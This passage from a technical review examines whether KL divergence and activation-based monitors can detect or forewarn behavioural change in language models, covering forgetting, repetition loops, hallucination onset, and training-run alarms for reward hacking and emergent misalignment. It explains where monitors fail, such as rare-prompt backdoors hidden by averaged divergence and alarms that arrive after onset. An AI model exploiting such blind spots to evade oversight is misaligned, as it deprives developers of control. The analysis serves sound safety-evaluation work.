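The probability of any behaviour can change by at most the square root of half the divergence, measured in nats over whole responses. A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore limits the change to 10 percentage points. A model that refused 30% of a set of requests will refuse between 20% and 40% of them after the change. The same limit applies to every other behaviour on those prompts, including behaviours that nobody tested.

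The guarantee weakens quickly as responses get longer. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in probability to $\sqrt{5/2} \approx 1.58$. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the inequality gives no information from 2 nats upwards. A related inequality by Bretagnolle and Huber, with $\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$ on the right-hand side, always gives a limit below 1, but at 5 nats it still allows a change of 99.7 percentage points.

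To guarantee a 10-point limit for 500-token responses, the average divergence would have to stay below 0.00004 nats per token. Thinking Machines measured noise about 25 times as large. The inequality is therefore most useful for very short answers. For a one-token answer, a divergence of 0.01 nats limits the change to 7 points.

An evaluator who knows how common a behaviour used to be can often get a tighter limit on its new rate. Merging all responses into two categories, with and without the behaviour, cannot raise the KL divergence. Suppose the behaviour used to occur in 0.1% of responses and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is 0.02 nats. Pinsker's inequality would allow a rise to 10.1%. But a rise to 1.3% would require a divergence of more than 0.02 nats, so the new rate can be no higher than about 1.2%, which is still twelve times the old rate.

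### Why a larger divergence need not mean a worse change

Pinsker's inequality gives only an upper limit, so the behaviour an evaluator cares about may have changed far less than the limit allows, or not at all. Suppose the earlier model opened 1% of its answers with a one-line summary, while the later model opens all of them that way and otherwise answers as before. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is then $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, even though the model's accuracy and refusal rate are unchanged.

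A much more serious change can produce a smaller divergence. If a harmful behaviour rises from 25% to 75% of responses and nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.55 nats, about an eighth of that caused by the new opening line. Averaged over 500 tokens, this is about 0.001 nats per token, which could be mistaken for noise.

Averaging over prompts can hide a change in the same way. If a model differs from its earlier version by 10 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and is identical on all the others, the average divergence is 0.001 nats per response. A divergence of 10 nats is enough for a response that used to occur about once in 22,000 attempts to occur every time. A divergence of 0.001 nats on every prompt would give the same average, but it could not change the probability of any behaviour by more than 2.2 percentage points on any of them.

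The inequality still holds when behaviour changes only on rare prompts, because the average divergence over prompts limits only the average change in behaviour. One prompt in 10,000 can move that average by at most 0.01 percentage points. A backdoor would cause this kind of rare change. Recording the largest divergence would reveal the affected prompt only if the test set included it, and a random sample of 1,000 prompts would miss it about nine times in ten.

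### RL's Razor

These examples show what is possible, but ordinary training may produce more regular changes. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) makes the strongest claim that divergence predicts behaviour. It argues that when a model is trained on a new task, its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on prompts from that task, predicts forgetting, the loss of abilities it already had on other tasks. If this is right, a developer could estimate forgetting without any data from the old tasks.

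They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and trained OpenVLA 7B, a robotics model, to pick up a can in a simulator. For each task they trained some models with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning, varying settings such as the learning rate. The reinforcement learning rewarded success and used no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of skills such as general knowledge, instruction following and coding, and tested the robotics model on opening and closing drawers. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their old abilities, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost much more at the same level of skill on the new task.

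To study the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built an experiment small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They taught a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as odd or even. The network could label a digit by outputting any digit of the same parity, so many different output distributions were fully correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

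Runs with both training methods fell on a single curve, with more forgetting at higher KL divergence. A quadratic fit using $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, the direction more sensitive to lost behaviour, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). The $R^2$ was 0.93 for the other direction, 0.80 for total variation distance, and between 0.34 and 0.58 for measures of change in the network's weights or activations. The quadratic fit was weaker for the language models ($R^2 = 0.71$), which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy.

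The small experiment also included an intervention, which is better evidence than a correlation. The researchers calculated which fully correct labeling was closest to the starting network's own predictions and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting networks forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and the amount depends on how far the training answers are from the starting model's predictions.

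Some divergence is unavoidable when a model learns a task. Suppose the starting model $p$ answers a question correctly with probability $p(S)$, where $S$ is the set of correct answers. For any distribution $q$ that is always correct,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-\log p(S)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)$$

The first term is the minimum divergence needed to become fully correct. A model that starts with 25% correct answers has to diverge by at least 1.4 nats, and one that starts with 1% has to diverge by at least 4.6. The second term is zero only if the model keeps its original correct answers in their original proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct solution closest to the original model, among those the model can represent. The total alone doesn't show whether a divergence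 of 5 nats came almost entirely from learning a hard task or mostly from changes that the task didn't require.

The $R^2$ of 0.71 for language models is weaker evidence than it appears, because the fit combines runs from both training methods, and the reinforcement-learning runs had both less divergence and less forgetting. Two separate clusters of points can produce a high $R^2$ even if divergence predicts forgetting poorly within each cluster. In the small experiment, the points from different methods lay on the same curve, which makes this explanation less likely there.

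Changes of format could also inflate the correlation. If a model learns to format its answers differently, its divergence rises, and it may score worse on benchmarks that require the old format without having lost any ability. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that low benchmark scores can reflect format mismatches as well as lost ability. To check, they compared how the models internally represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, a model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and one trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 0.56, although both were about equally good at the new task. This suggests that format does not explain the whole difference between the methods, but it doesn't show how much of the correlation depends on format.

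### Tests on other models and tasks

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the claim on models learning facts from two collections of documents, one of 5,000 synthetic news articles that contradicted what the models knew and one of 3,226 biomedical documents. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with several methods and measured each trained model's average KL divergence per token from the starting model on the training documents. The table shows how this divergence correlated with forgetting on two benchmarks. A positive value means that models with more divergence forgot more.

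| Model | Training documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

All four correlations are positive for the news articles, but three of the four are negative for the biomedical documents. Each is based on only six data points, a limitation that Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. None of these correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level, which with six points requires a value above about 0.81 or below about −0.81. The standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.55 runs from about −0.94 to +0.47, so the data don't establish a negative relationship, but they make a strong positive one unlikely for that model, benchmark and set of documents.

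Two differences from the original experiments might explain the result. The biomedical documents caused less forgetting overall, so there was less variation to explain. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news articles lowered Llama's instruction-following score by 17 points, while fine-tuning on the biomedical documents did not lower it. Padmanabhan and colleagues also measured the divergence on documents written by others, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues studied how models respond to task prompts. Either way, a developer can't assume that a curve fitted on one kind of training will hold for another.

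*TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports the original claim. It compared several kinds of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and with its own method, which trains a model on answers from the model's earlier checkpoints. Methods that moved the model further from its starting point on new-task prompts also caused more forgetting. Like the fit in *RL's Razor*, this comparison pools different training methods, so it is better evidence about which method to choose than about what will happen later in a particular run.

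### Bounds on forgetting and the choice of prompts

A mathematical guarantee about forgetting needs the divergence on prompts from the old task. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive one in three steps. First, if scores on the old task span a range $B$, the average score can change by at most $B$ times the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality then replaces that distance with the KL divergence over whole responses. Finally, the chain rule turns this divergence into the maximum response length $H$ times the average divergence per token, $\bar D$. Writing $\eta$ for the average score,

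$$|\eta_{\text{old}}-\eta_{\text{new}}|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

Here $\bar D$ is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ over responses that the old model writes to old-task prompts. For accuracy, $B$ is 1, so 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens again gives a useless limit of 1.58. Khan and colleagues prove a similar bound with a constant twice as large, which at 0.02 nats would allow a 20-point change instead of a 10-point one. Their bound takes the square root for each prompt before averaging, which helps when the divergence is concentrated on a few prompts.

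Neither bound supports the use of new-task prompts. A model could have zero divergence on every chemistry question and still write nonsense whenever someone asks for a poem. Luo and colleagues argue that new-task divergence can stand in for old-task divergence only if the two kinds of prompts are similar enough. The pattern in *RL's Razor* is therefore an empirical regularity, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism behind it.

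Luo and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning avoids forgetting. They suspected that earlier studies had underestimated forgetting because they used old datasets, which the models might have seen in pretraining. They therefore trained Qwen3-VL models on five recent image-and-text tasks, one after another, covering medicine, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The models forgot a good deal. With GRPO and no KL penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59% when tested on each task immediately after learning it, but 48% across all five tasks at the end. With supervised fine-tuning, the average fell further, from 63% to 40%.

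They then added a penalty on the KL divergence measured on the current task. The table compares the two versions of GRPO.

| Model size | KL penalty | Average accuracy just after each task (%) | Average accuracy at the end (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | No | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| 4 billion | Yes | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |
| 2 billion | No | 55.90 | 44.29 | 11.61 |
| 2 billion | Yes | 48.82 | 42.32 | 6.50 |

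Luo and colleagues' results are more favourable to the penalty than their conclusion that it makes learning harder without reliably preventing forgetting. With the penalty, both models lost less after each task, and the 4-billion-parameter model ended almost 4 points higher. The 2-billion-parameter model ended 2 points lower, mainly because it had learned the tasks less well in the first place, which also left it with less to forget.

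This experiment is only an indirect test of *RL's Razor*. Luo and colleagues say that paper is about the KL penalty in GRPO, but Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty and made a claim about measured divergence. Even if divergence predicts forgetting well, a penalty can fail to prevent forgetting because it is too weak or because it interferes with learning. Padmanabhan and colleagues' results with a KL penalty were just as mixed. After training on the news articles, the penalty raised the smaller Qwen 2.5 model's mathematics score from 24% to 36%, close to its original 37%. It raised the larger model's score only from 24% to 28%, far below its original 50%.

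Luo and colleagues' method, CPO, limits changes to the weights that changed most during earlier tasks. It produced much less divergence on old-task prompts than GSPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 70% on tasks just after training on them with either method, but ended at 67% with CPO and 56% with GSPO. This is what we would expect if old-task divergence tracks forgetting, although comparing two methods can't show how closely. Old-task divergence is also of limited use for monitoring, since a developer who has the old-task prompts can usually test the old abilities directly.

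### Amount, kind and timing

Even if divergence tracked forgetting very closely, it would predict only how much a model loses in total, not which abilities are affected. When Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on the news articles, the model lost 25 points in mathematics, 15 in instruction following and 9 in coding, but gained 1 point on a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about stories. All these changes occurred in one trained model, which has a single divergence from its starting point on the training documents.

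The model's training history was a much better guide to which abilities would decline. The model lost the most in skills it had acquired after pretraining, when its developers trained it to be an assistant. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that each benchmark's gain from that stage correlated with its later loss, at between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth, Qwen3-8B. Each correlation is based on only seven benchmarks. They interpret this as fine-tuning pushing the model back towards its pretrained state.

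Qwen3-8B had become worse at a set of difficult reasoning tasks during its assistant training, and fine-tuning on the news articles raised its score on them from 47% to 54%. The same fine-tuning lowered its instruction-following score by 10 points. Both changes can add to the divergence from the starting model, so the size of the divergence alone doesn't show whether the model improved or got worse.

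None of this evidence shows that divergence rises before behaviour changes. Shenfeld and colleagues compared each model's divergence with its forgetting at the same point in training. A curve fitted to such measurements could help a developer estimate how much a model has already forgotten, but to forecast future forgetting, the developer would also have to predict how the divergence will change. Their fitted curve is smooth and has no threshold at which a new behaviour begins, so it suits a gradual loss of ability better than a sudden change such as the onset of reward hacking.

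Khan and colleagues give a rare step-by-step record of divergence during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics and measured its divergence from the answers it was learning to imitate, rather than from the starting model. When each question has a single reference answer, this divergence equals the negative log-probability of that answer. They tracked it on held-out questions, along with accuracy on science questions that were not part of the training.

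| Training step | Negative log-probability of held-out answers | Accuracy on science questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 | 66.9% |
| 500 | 0.92 | 59.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 52.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.67 | 49.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 45.2% |

Science accuracy fell from the start, even while the held-out measure was still improving. By step 1,000, accuracy had dropped 14.6 points, about two thirds of its eventual 21.7-point loss. Khan and colleagues treat the rise in the held-out measure after that step as a sign that the model is drifting in a way that harms its other abilities, but a developer who waited for that rise would have learned of the harm only after most of it had occurred.

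## Testing whether an alarm comes before the failure

De Negri and colleagues designed a protocol called PREWARN to test whether a monitor's alarm comes before the failure and how often it goes off when nothing is wrong. It applies to failures that begin at a particular token of a response. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. People, or a judge model whose labels people check, decide which responses failed and mark the onset, the first token of each failure.
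2. The monitor gives every token a score, using only what is known when the model generates that token. On a set of validation responses, the evaluator finds the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within the budget. With 1,000 healthy responses and a budget of 5%, at most 50 of them may trigger an alarm.
3. The evaluator runs the monitor on new responses without changing the threshold.
4. For each failed response, the evaluator compares the position of the first alarm with the onset.

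The detection rate is the share of failed responses that trigger an alarm at any point. The early-warning rate is the share of those detected responses whose first alarm came before the onset. The early-warning rate means little without the detection rate, because a monitor that detects only one failure in a hundred still has an early-warning rate of 100% if that one alarm came before the onset.

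A long lead time also can't be judged without the false-alarm rate. De Negri and colleagues describe an earlier monitor for repetition in reasoning models that had lead times of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens but false-positive rates of 24 to 34%. A developer who stopped every flagged response would have stopped roughly three in ten of the healthy ones.

### Why a good classifier may give no warning

Researchers usually evaluate monitors by AUROC (the AUC used earlier), which measures how well a monitor's scores separate failed responses from healthy ones. A response's score is normally the highest score among its tokens, regardless of position. If a response starts to loop at token 500, a peak of 0.9 counts the same whether it comes at token 300, before the loop starts, or at token 3,000, after it.

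De Negri and colleagues demonstrated the problem by rearranging the scores of real monitors. When they kept only the highest score in each response, 1 to 2% of first alarms came before the onset, compared with 95 to 96% when they shuffled each response's scores at random. The AUROC was the same in both cases, which shows how little it depends on timing. Nobody could deploy the shuffled version, because it moves scores from the end of a response to the beginning.

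They also tried a rule that raises an alarm when a response reaches the limit of 4,096 tokens. Looping responses always reach the limit and healthy ones rarely do, so the rule had an AUROC of about 0.999 on every model, but it raises the alarm only at the last token.

The same problem occurs in medicine. De Negri and colleagues cite an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but 0.62 over those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Over those made before clinicians had begun to test or treat for sepsis, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

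### Repetition loops in three models

De Negri and colleagues applied PREWARN to responses that repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. They ran 3,630 prompts through Apertus-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, sampling ten responses per prompt from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. The main test set had 365 prompts, which produced 116 looping responses from Apertus, 284 from Llama and 315 from Mistral, or 3 to 9% of each model's responses.

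Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the responses that reached the limit, and human reviewers checked all of its labels in the test sets. They confirmed at least 97% of the loops it found but changed where many of them began. In ten of the 139 confirmed Apertus loops, Claude had marked the start 380 to 1,250 tokens too late, so an alarm well inside the loop would have counted as an early warning.

One of the monitors averages the negative log-probability of the last few hundred tokens. It raises an alarm when the average is unusually low, which means that the model has been assigning unusually high probability to its own text. Another, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the network's internal activations at one layer. The table compares the monitors, at a budget of 5%, with random alarms that have the same small chance of flagging each token. The last column is the detection rate times the early-warning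 rate, which is the share of all failures that the monitor warned of in time.

| Model | Monitor | Detection rate | Early-warning rate | Median first alarm | Share of all failures warned of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Random alarms | 0.32 | 0.246 | 985 tokens late | 8% |
| Apertus | Negative log-probability | 1.00 | 0.129 | 400 tokens late | 13% |
| Apertus | Activation probe | 1.00 | 0.658 | 172 tokens early | 66% |
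| Llama | Random alarms | 0.29 | 0.340 | 632 tokens late | 10% |
| Llama | Negative log-probability | 0.94 | 0.097 | 945 tokens late | 9% |
| Llama | Activation probe | 1.00 | 0.594 | 137 tokens early | 59% |
| Mistral | Random alarms | 0.35 | 0.167 | 1,254 tokens late | 6% |
| Mistral | Negative log-probability | 0.98 | 0.052 | 347 tokens late | 5% |
| Mistral | Activation probe | 0.99 | 0.262 | 108 tokens late | 26% |

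Random alarms show how much warning chance alone would give. On Apertus, the log-probability monitor warned of 15 of the 116 failures, and random alarms would have warned of about 9. Random alarms still have almost twice the monitor's early-warning rate there, because that rate counts only failed responses in which an alarm went off, and random alarms go off in only about a third of failed responses. On Llama and Mistral, the monitor warned of slightly fewer failures than random alarms would have. The model's confidence in its own tokens therefore gave little or no warning beyond chance.

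Averaging over several hundred tokens causes part of the delay, since the window takes time to fill with repeated text. Shorter windows did not help, because healthy responses also contain short stretches of near-certain tokens. A monitor with a very short window could keep false alarms within the 1% limit only by flagging almost nothing.

The probe's results on Apertus and Llama suggest that these models' activations contain some sign of the coming loop. On Mistral, however, the probe flagged tokens just before the loop about as often as tokens long before it. Training small adapters in the layers below the probe raised Mistral's early-warning rate only to 0.393, and the median alarm still came 44 tokens late. Mistral's activations may contain no sign of the loop until it begins.

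The comparison between the two monitors is not quite fair. De Negri and colleagues trained the probe on labelled loops to raise an alarm from 256 tokens before the onset, while the log-probability monitor is a fixed formula that responds only to high confidence, so it cannot detect a fall in confidence before the loop. A monitor trained on the same log-probabilities might do better. Response length may also explain some of the probe's success. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically began after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could do fairly well just by flagging long responses.

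The false-alarm budget strongly affects how often and how early the probe warns of a failure. At a budget of 1%, the Apertus probe's early-warning rate fell to 0.428 and its median alarm came 38 tokens after the onset. At 10%, the rate rose to 0.750 and the median alarm came 253 tokens before the onset. When failures are rare, even a 5% budget can produce more false alarms than timely warnings. Among 10,000 Apertus responses, about 320 would loop, and the probe would warn of about 210 of them in time and raise about 480 false alarms.

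A threshold may not suit new kinds of prompts. On competitive programming and medical questions, which were not in the training or validation data, the Llama probe's early-warning rate fell from 0.594 to 0.20. It also raised alarms on only 0.3% of healthy responses, so the threshold was effectively much stricter on these prompts. A developer who checked only the false-alarm rate would have thought the monitor had improved.

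All of this concerns one kind of failure, and De Negri and colleagues did not measure divergence from a reference model. A monitor that did could behave quite differently. An earlier version of the model would probably also predict repeated text with confidence, so the two versions might agree more once the loop had begun. Their experiment does not show whether divergence rises before the loop begins.

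### Divergence from a reference within a response or conversation

*The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) measures the KL divergence between two runs of the same model at every token of a response. One run stores its intermediate results in a cache and the other recomputes them, which leads to small numerical differences. The paper also records the first token at which the two texts differ, which gives a clear onset. Whether a numerical difference changed the text depended on how close the model was to choosing another token, rather than on the size of the divergence. In Yuan and colleagues' near-tie between "know" and "have", about 0.002 nats was enough to change the word, while the earlier three-token example reaches 0.147 nats without changing the greedy choice. An alarm based on the average divergence could therefore miss the small shift that changes the text. But two runs can also choose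 different words without either failing.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far several open models diverged from GPT-4.1 over whole conversations. At every turn, they gave each open model and GPT-4.1 the same conversation so far and computed $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, with GPT-4.1 as the reference $p$. In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a chattier style and personal anecdotes. In the other, the models played shop or airline customers with fixed goals.

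The divergence fluctuated around a steady level instead of growing from turn to turn. In the customer task, reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12%, and a judge model gave their responses higher marks. Dongre and colleagues suggest that something pulls a model back when it drifts too far. To test this, they fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

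$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+b\,D_t$$

The slope $b$ was negative in every case, so lower values tended to follow high ones. But independent noise around a constant level would produce the same pattern, because an average value usually follows an unusually high one. Such noise gives a slope of −1 and an $R^2$ of 0.5. Without reminders, Llama 3.1 70B had a slope of −1.05 and an $R^2$ of 0.49. These fits are consistent with a steady level of divergence, but they are not evidence of a force that restores it.

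Dongre and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold or mark the turn at which a model first failed, so their results can't show whether an alarm would have come before the failure. The rewriting task could be used to test this, because a program can check the word limit. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to write 100 to 130 words. It wrote 118 at turn 1, 170 at turn 2 and 160 at turn 3, and went back to 125 after a reminder at turn 4. An evaluator could count turn 2 as the first failure and check whether the divergence at turn 1 was already higher than in conversations where the model kept to the limit.

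GPT-4.1 is also a different model from the one under test, not an earlier version of it, so much of the divergence may reflect permanent differences in style. Dongre and colleagues acknowledge that a different reference model could give different values. The two models also use different tokenisers, so the absolute values depend on how one matches their vocabularies.

### How quickly a monitor can react

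Statisticians have long studied how fast an observer can notice that a stream of measurements has changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this research to language models. The alarm comes when a statistic first exceeds a threshold, which the evaluator sets to limit false alarms.

The classic method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It adds up the evidence that a change has happened and never lets the total fall below zero:

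$$C_t=\max\{C_{t-1}+\ell_t,\;0\}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \ell_t=\log p_1(x_t)-\log p_0(x_t)$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the distributions of the measurement $x_t$ before and after the change. After the change, each measurement adds $\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_0)$ to the sum of log-ratios on average. If the monitor may raise one false alarm per $\gamma$ measurements, the average delay can't be much shorter than

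$$\frac{\log\gamma}{\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_0)}$$

when $\gamma$ is large. In the three-token example, the later model diverges from the reference by 0.147 nats per token. An observer who knew both distributions and accepted one false alarm per 100 tokens would need about 31 tokens to notice the switch. With one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, it would take about 63.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied this theory to hallucinations, claims in a response that its sources do not support. Annotators had marked the hallucinated tokens in 943 of 2,700 test responses. The monitors combined 33 measurements per token, including the generating model's log-probabilities. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best monitors caught less than a third of the onsets, with a delay of 11 to 13 tokens. When Itkin counted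 every miss as the longest possible delay, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

Allowing one false alarm per 100 tokens is also lenient. Responses in this dataset have about 120 tokens, so if false alarms were independent, roughly 70% of healthy responses would trigger at least one. Limiting that to 1% of responses would require a rate of about one false alarm per 10,000 tokens.

De Negri and colleagues point out that Itkin treats an alarm before the onset as a miss. This is reasonable for measuring delay, because any earlier alarm is false under the theory's assumption that nothing changes before the onset. Early warning is possible only if that assumption is wrong and some measurement changes before the behaviour does, so a fast detector is not evidence that a warning sign exists. For some monitors, even the delay is unknown. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding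 for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses entropy and token log-probabilities, but leaves to future work the annotated change points needed to measure its delay.

### Applying the protocol to training runs

In a training run, checkpoints take the place of tokens and the whole run takes the place of a response. The test then needs much more compute, since a run of many hours may provide only one onset.

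The evaluator first chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the rule for dating the behaviour's onset, such as the first checkpoint at which at least 5% of sampled answers show it. Too few samples make the measured onset unreliable. If the true rate is still 4%, a batch of 100 answers will reach 5% in 37% of cases, and a batch of 1,000 in about 7%.

In this test, the monitor may use only the current checkpoint and earlier ones. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) provides a simple measure that meets this condition, the KL divergence of the checkpoint's next-token distribution from the base model's, averaged over a fixed set of prompts. An evaluator can compute it as soon as the checkpoint exists, unlike a score from a two-sided window, which requires later checkpoints.

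To set the threshold, the evaluator needs runs in which the behaviour never appeared. With 40 such runs and a false-alarm limit of 5%, two may raise an alarm. The evaluator records the highest value the measure reached in each run and sets the threshold just above the third highest of these 40 values. If a new run without the behaviour resembles the other 40, it has a 3 in 41 chance of exceeding the threshold, or 7.3%. That is slightly over the limit, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2 to 17%. Setting the threshold just above the second-highest value lowers the chance to 2 in 41, or 4.9%.

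The guarantee weakens quickly with fewer calibration runs. If the threshold is just above the highest value in $n$ calibration runs, a new healthy run exceeds it with probability $1/(n+1)$. That probability is one in three with two runs, and the evaluator needs at least 19 to bring it down to 5%.

Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, ran a test of this kind on a monitor that tracked how widely a model's internal representations spread over different directions. Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B normally for 300 steps, then continued in four ways. One copy carried on as before, and the other three received harmful treatments, such as a learning rate 15 times too high or the same eight examples over and over. Wang did this with three random seeds, each time calibrating the monitor on the healthy runs from only two seeds and testing it on the third.

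The monitor detected all three kinds of damage with every seed, within 10 to 60 steps of the split, but it also raised false alarms on healthy runs that were not used to calibrate it. Wang also compared it with a simpler alarm based on held-out loss, which is the average negative log-probability of text that the model has not trained on. The monitor came first in only one of nine tests, by 10 steps, so the simpler alarm was about as fast. The monitor's lead might have looked impressive if Wang had compared it only with the moment the damage became severe.

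Wang also found that the direction of the change depended on the kind of damage. Repeating eight examples raised the held-out loss by 75% relative to a healthy run but made the representations more spread out, whereas researchers usually expect them to become less spread out as a model gets worse. A monitor that checked only for a decrease would have rated the most damaged model as the healthiest. An evaluator should therefore fix the direction of the alarm before seeing the test runs, or test for both directions while keeping the same overall limit on false alarms.

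Calibration runs also have to resemble the runs that will be monitored. Deng and colleagues found that changing the learning rate, the order of tasks or the number of sampled answers can shift the onset of reward hacking, even with the same starting model. The healthy runs must also change the model by more than a small amount. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found that harmless fine-tuning can also shift a model's activations substantially. A threshold based on runs with little change would therefore trigger an alarm in almost any successful training run.

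Nghiem and colleagues also measured lead time across checkpoints. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They used activations to estimate the share of misaligned answers, and defined the onset as the point where the measured share passed 6%. The alarm came before the onset in only 4 of 24 harmful runs and at the same checkpoint in 16, so the median lead was zero. The monitor may still make it unnecessary to test every checkpoint, but it usually gave no extra time to act.

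Scoring each checkpoint separately would count those four early alarms as false, because the checkpoints were still below 6% and so labelled safe. It would also understate how often a healthy run triggers a false alarm. Nghiem and colleagues' monitors flagged 2% of safe checkpoints. At that rate, a healthy run with 13 checkpoints would trigger at least one alarm 23% of the time if errors were independent. The false-alarm budget should therefore apply to whole runs.

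The evaluator then repeats the test over several seeds and counts each run once, since neighbouring checkpoints are not independent. If the alarm comes before the onset in four of five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the early-warning rate is still wide, at about 28% to 99%. Alarms can also come early by chance. In a run of 100 checkpoints with the onset at checkpoint 81, a single alarm at a random checkpoint would be early 80% of the time. Setting a maximum lead for warnings also helps, because an alarm thousands of steps before the onset may be unrelated to it.

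### Comparing the monitor with direct sampling

A divergence monitor is only worth using if it gives more warning than reading sampled answers at the same cost. The number of answers to read depends on how rare the behaviour is:

| Share of answers with the behaviour | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Sampling 299 answers from a checkpoint gives a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers. At 500 tokens each, that is about 150,000 generated tokens per checkpoint. Estimating the KL divergence on the later model's own text also requires generating that text, then scoring it with both versions. If the estimate uses 299 full answers, the evaluator already has enough samples to look for the behaviour directly. The divergence saves computation only if it needs much less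 new text, for example because it uses only the first token of each answer or a fixed set of existing texts. It may also help when nobody has a reliable way to recognise the behaviour in an answer.

Direct sampling has to meet the same limit on false alarms. If a healthy model already shows the behaviour in 0.1% of answers, 299 samples have a 26% chance of including at least one case. An alarm triggered by a single case would therefore go off in almost every run with 20 checkpoints. Requiring three cases at one checkpoint lowers the chance of a false alarm over the whole run to about 7%, but it also lowers the chance of catching a rise to 1% at any given checkpoint from 95% to 58%.

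Direct sampling needs a great many answers to measure a behaviour that appears in one answer out of 10,000. Importance sampling, which deliberately makes rare answers more common and then corrects for this, can reduce that number. But a very rare behaviour also adds very little to the average divergence. If its rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000 and nothing else changes, the KL divergence over a whole response can be as small as 0.0004 nats, and Thinking Machines measured more noise than that on a single token. The log-probability of the behaviour itself, however, would rise by 4.6 nats.

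## Evidence from supervised fine-tuning

Researchers who fine-tune models on examples of bad behaviour often report that the behaviour appears suddenly. If the probabilities behind it rise gradually, monitoring them could give a warning. But the scoring method can also make a gradual change look sudden.

### Jumps that come from the metric

The argument about metrics began with model size, not training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, which would make it impossible to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric might produce these jumps in ability. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match jump as models grow,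 while token probabilities change smoothly.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gives each right token the same probability $p$, it produces the whole answer with probability $p^{10}$:

| Probability of each token | Log-probability of the answer | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −6.93 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | −2.23 | 11% |
| 0.90 | −1.05 | 35% |
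| 0.95 | −0.51 | 60% |
| 0.99 | −0.10 | 90% |

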